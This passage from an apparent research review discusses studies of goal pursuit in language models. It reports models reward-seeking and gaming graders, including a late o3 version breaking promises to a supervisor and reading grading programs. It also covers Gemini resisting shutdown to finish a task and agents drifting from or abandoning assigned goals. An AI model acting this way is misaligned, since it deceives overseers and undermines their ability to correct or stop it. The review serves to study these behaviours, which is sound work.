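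The ethical content suggests a simple account on which the model warns people in order to stop the abuse. If so, it should be keen to warn a regulator or a reporter. Aditya and Gerson changed the recipient and found the opposite:

| Recipient of the email | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A regulator | 23% |
| A landlord | 11% |

The warnings seem to depend more on whether the reader has money at stake than on whether the reader could do anything about the surveillance. Stopping the abuse is therefore less likely to be the further goal, though a model might also have other reasons to be careful about what it sends to a reporter. Interpreting the first result is also complicated, because removing the ethical content removes much of what there was to warn anyone about. Aditya and Gerson say it is often hard to know exactly what such a change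 alters.

### Changing what the grader wants

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a model's outputs. A model whose goal is to do what its users ask and one whose goal is to score well with the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users ask for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two by changing what the model believes about the grader.

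The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They didn't describe the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

Their first version taught the model only about one party, and it didn't work. If a model learns that the grader likes one style of code and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

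gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when users prefer *f*).

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for a model that always follows users, and 0 for a model that ignores both. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented European law.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to what they read about all the parties.

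In another test, two copies of the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish their task only by using it. One had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
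| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the higher rate even before it read any of the documents. It mostly stopped when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. A second test, in which the model faced pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

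This is a counterfactual test of promise-keeping, and the late version of the model does badly on it. It keeps its promise when it thinks this will please the grader and rarely otherwise, so its behaviour follows the grader's approval as an agent follows a key that somebody has moved. Promise-keeping therefore looks like a means for this model, and the grader's approval looks closer to the end.

Some evidence suggests that this is more than a habit of conforming to whatever documents associate with the word "grader". Both early and late versions searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of runs on tasks designed to reveal such behaviour. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model reasoned about this and answered 4. Looking for new information about what the grader rewards is the sort of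 flexibility we expect in pursuit, though a model could also have learned to open grading files as a routine.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the test correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect that the training hadn't worked well on this copy, since the original model already favoured the grader. A single gap is harder to interpret than a change in the gap. The test did better on models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one of them, this training had raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

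The trend across training comes from one run of one family of models, and it was weaker on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. It also depends on the added documents having changed only the intended beliefs.

Even if the late version of o3 does pursue the grader's approval, approval could be its final goal or a subgoal. For example, it might please the grader to avoid being modified, and so protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both cases. A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, suggests separating them by changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that pleases graders for the sake of those goals should stop when it believes they have no such power, while a model that values approval for its own sake should continue. This is Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting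 the link between a means and its end. The post suggests that today's models probably seek approval for its own sake, but it acknowledges that the existing results fit either account.

### Finishing the task or staying on

Researchers disagree about whether models that resist shutdown are trying to preserve themselves. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that this resistance varies with the model and the wording of its instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined one disputed case using Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model. While the model was solving a set of maths problems, it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it could submit its answers. The researchers counted it as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately.

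| Version of the task (1,000 runs each) | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The version in the last row is the closest to opening the locked door in advance. Once the model had submitted its answers, staying on no longer helped with the task, and the model stopped resisting. A model that wanted to stay on for its own sake should have resisted just as much. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

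It isn't clear that staying on was a subgoal in most of the runs counted as non-compliance. Besides sometimes interfering with the shutdown, the model tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which protects the answers but doesn't keep the model running. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it had to complete the task or at least keep its progress. This suggests that it was trying to submit its answers, and that preventing the shutdown was one of several ways to do so.

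Some runs may have had a different explanation. In 89% of the cases where the model was told to allow shutdown but didn't comply immediately, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. If it took getting around the shutdown to be the real puzzle, then doing so was the task and not a means to anything else.

Google DeepMind concludes that the resistance to shutdown came from ambiguous instructions. In the comments on the post, one critic objects that if staying on were an instrumental goal, we would expect a model to resist shutdown only while it has something to finish. On this view, clear instructions outweigh that goal but don't show that it was never there. A defender of the post replies that a model can see that shutdown would interrupt its current task without having any general tendency to preserve itself.

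Both are right about the case they describe. The experiment is evidence against self-preservation as a final goal, but it doesn't show whether the model will try to stay on when it needs to in order to finish another task. The third row is less useful for this question than the last, because telling the model that shutdown comes first changes what it is supposed to achieve. Google DeepMind also found that clarified instructions written by other researchers worked less well than its own, and it acknowledges that the models may have a mild preference for staying on.

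### Aims that outlast their use

Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when its task was done, but agents that work for a long time sometimes fail to give up an intermediate aim. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *goal drift* for when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. In its example, an agent that checks answers for a team rejects ones that are already good enough, because it puts too much weight on approving only answers that are beyond doubt.

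Others use the term more broadly, for any departure from an assigned goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested several models from 2024 and 2025 as managers of a simulated investment fund. In the test that bears most directly on subgoals, the instructions told the agent to minimise emissions as an instrumental goal until a certain threshold had passed, and then to maximise profit. The agent had to notice the threshold for itself. No investment served both aims, so the researchers could read the agent's priorities from its holdings:

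drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

If the agent should be maximising profit but still has 30% of its budget in low-emission stocks and the rest in profitable ones, its drift is 0.3.

The newer models consistently recognised that the goal had changed, and most had low drift over the next ten steps, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. The researchers then made the test harder by having GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, manage the fund through the emissions phase and ten steps beyond it. Each newer model then took over with that history in its context. When the emissions phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten steps.

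The others put new money into profitable stocks, in line with their new goal, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. If they had still been pursuing low emissions, they should have put the new money into low-emission stocks too. Menon and colleagues reasonably count this behaviour as drift, since the instructions explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget for the current goal. But it looks more like a failure to undo the results of an old goal than continued pursuit of it. Only the purchases distinguish the two, and a drift score combines them with the holdings.

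In another test, each model managed the fund for profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. A model that carries on after a silent change may not have noticed it, so this test gives little evidence of how strongly the model holds its old aim. The first test avoids that problem because the models named the new goal and still kept the old stocks.

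Agents can also stop too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to find a set number of valid items, and a separate program checked the count. Claude Code and Codex CLI, running models from earlier in 2026, completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but with 100 items they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition. An agent working towards 100 valid items should notice duplicates and replace them. An agent that stops short may have lost count, or may have pursued each item without pursuing the total.

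These experiments mostly test whether an aim lasts, not whether the agent will overcome obstacles to it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked for internal states that encode a goal throughout the many tokens a model writes to carry it out. The study also tested whether models kept pursuing the goal when something got in the way, which is persistence in Nagel's sense, and found that models of the size it examined did not do so consistently. A model can therefore keep a goal in its activations throughout a task without reliably finding another way to reach it.
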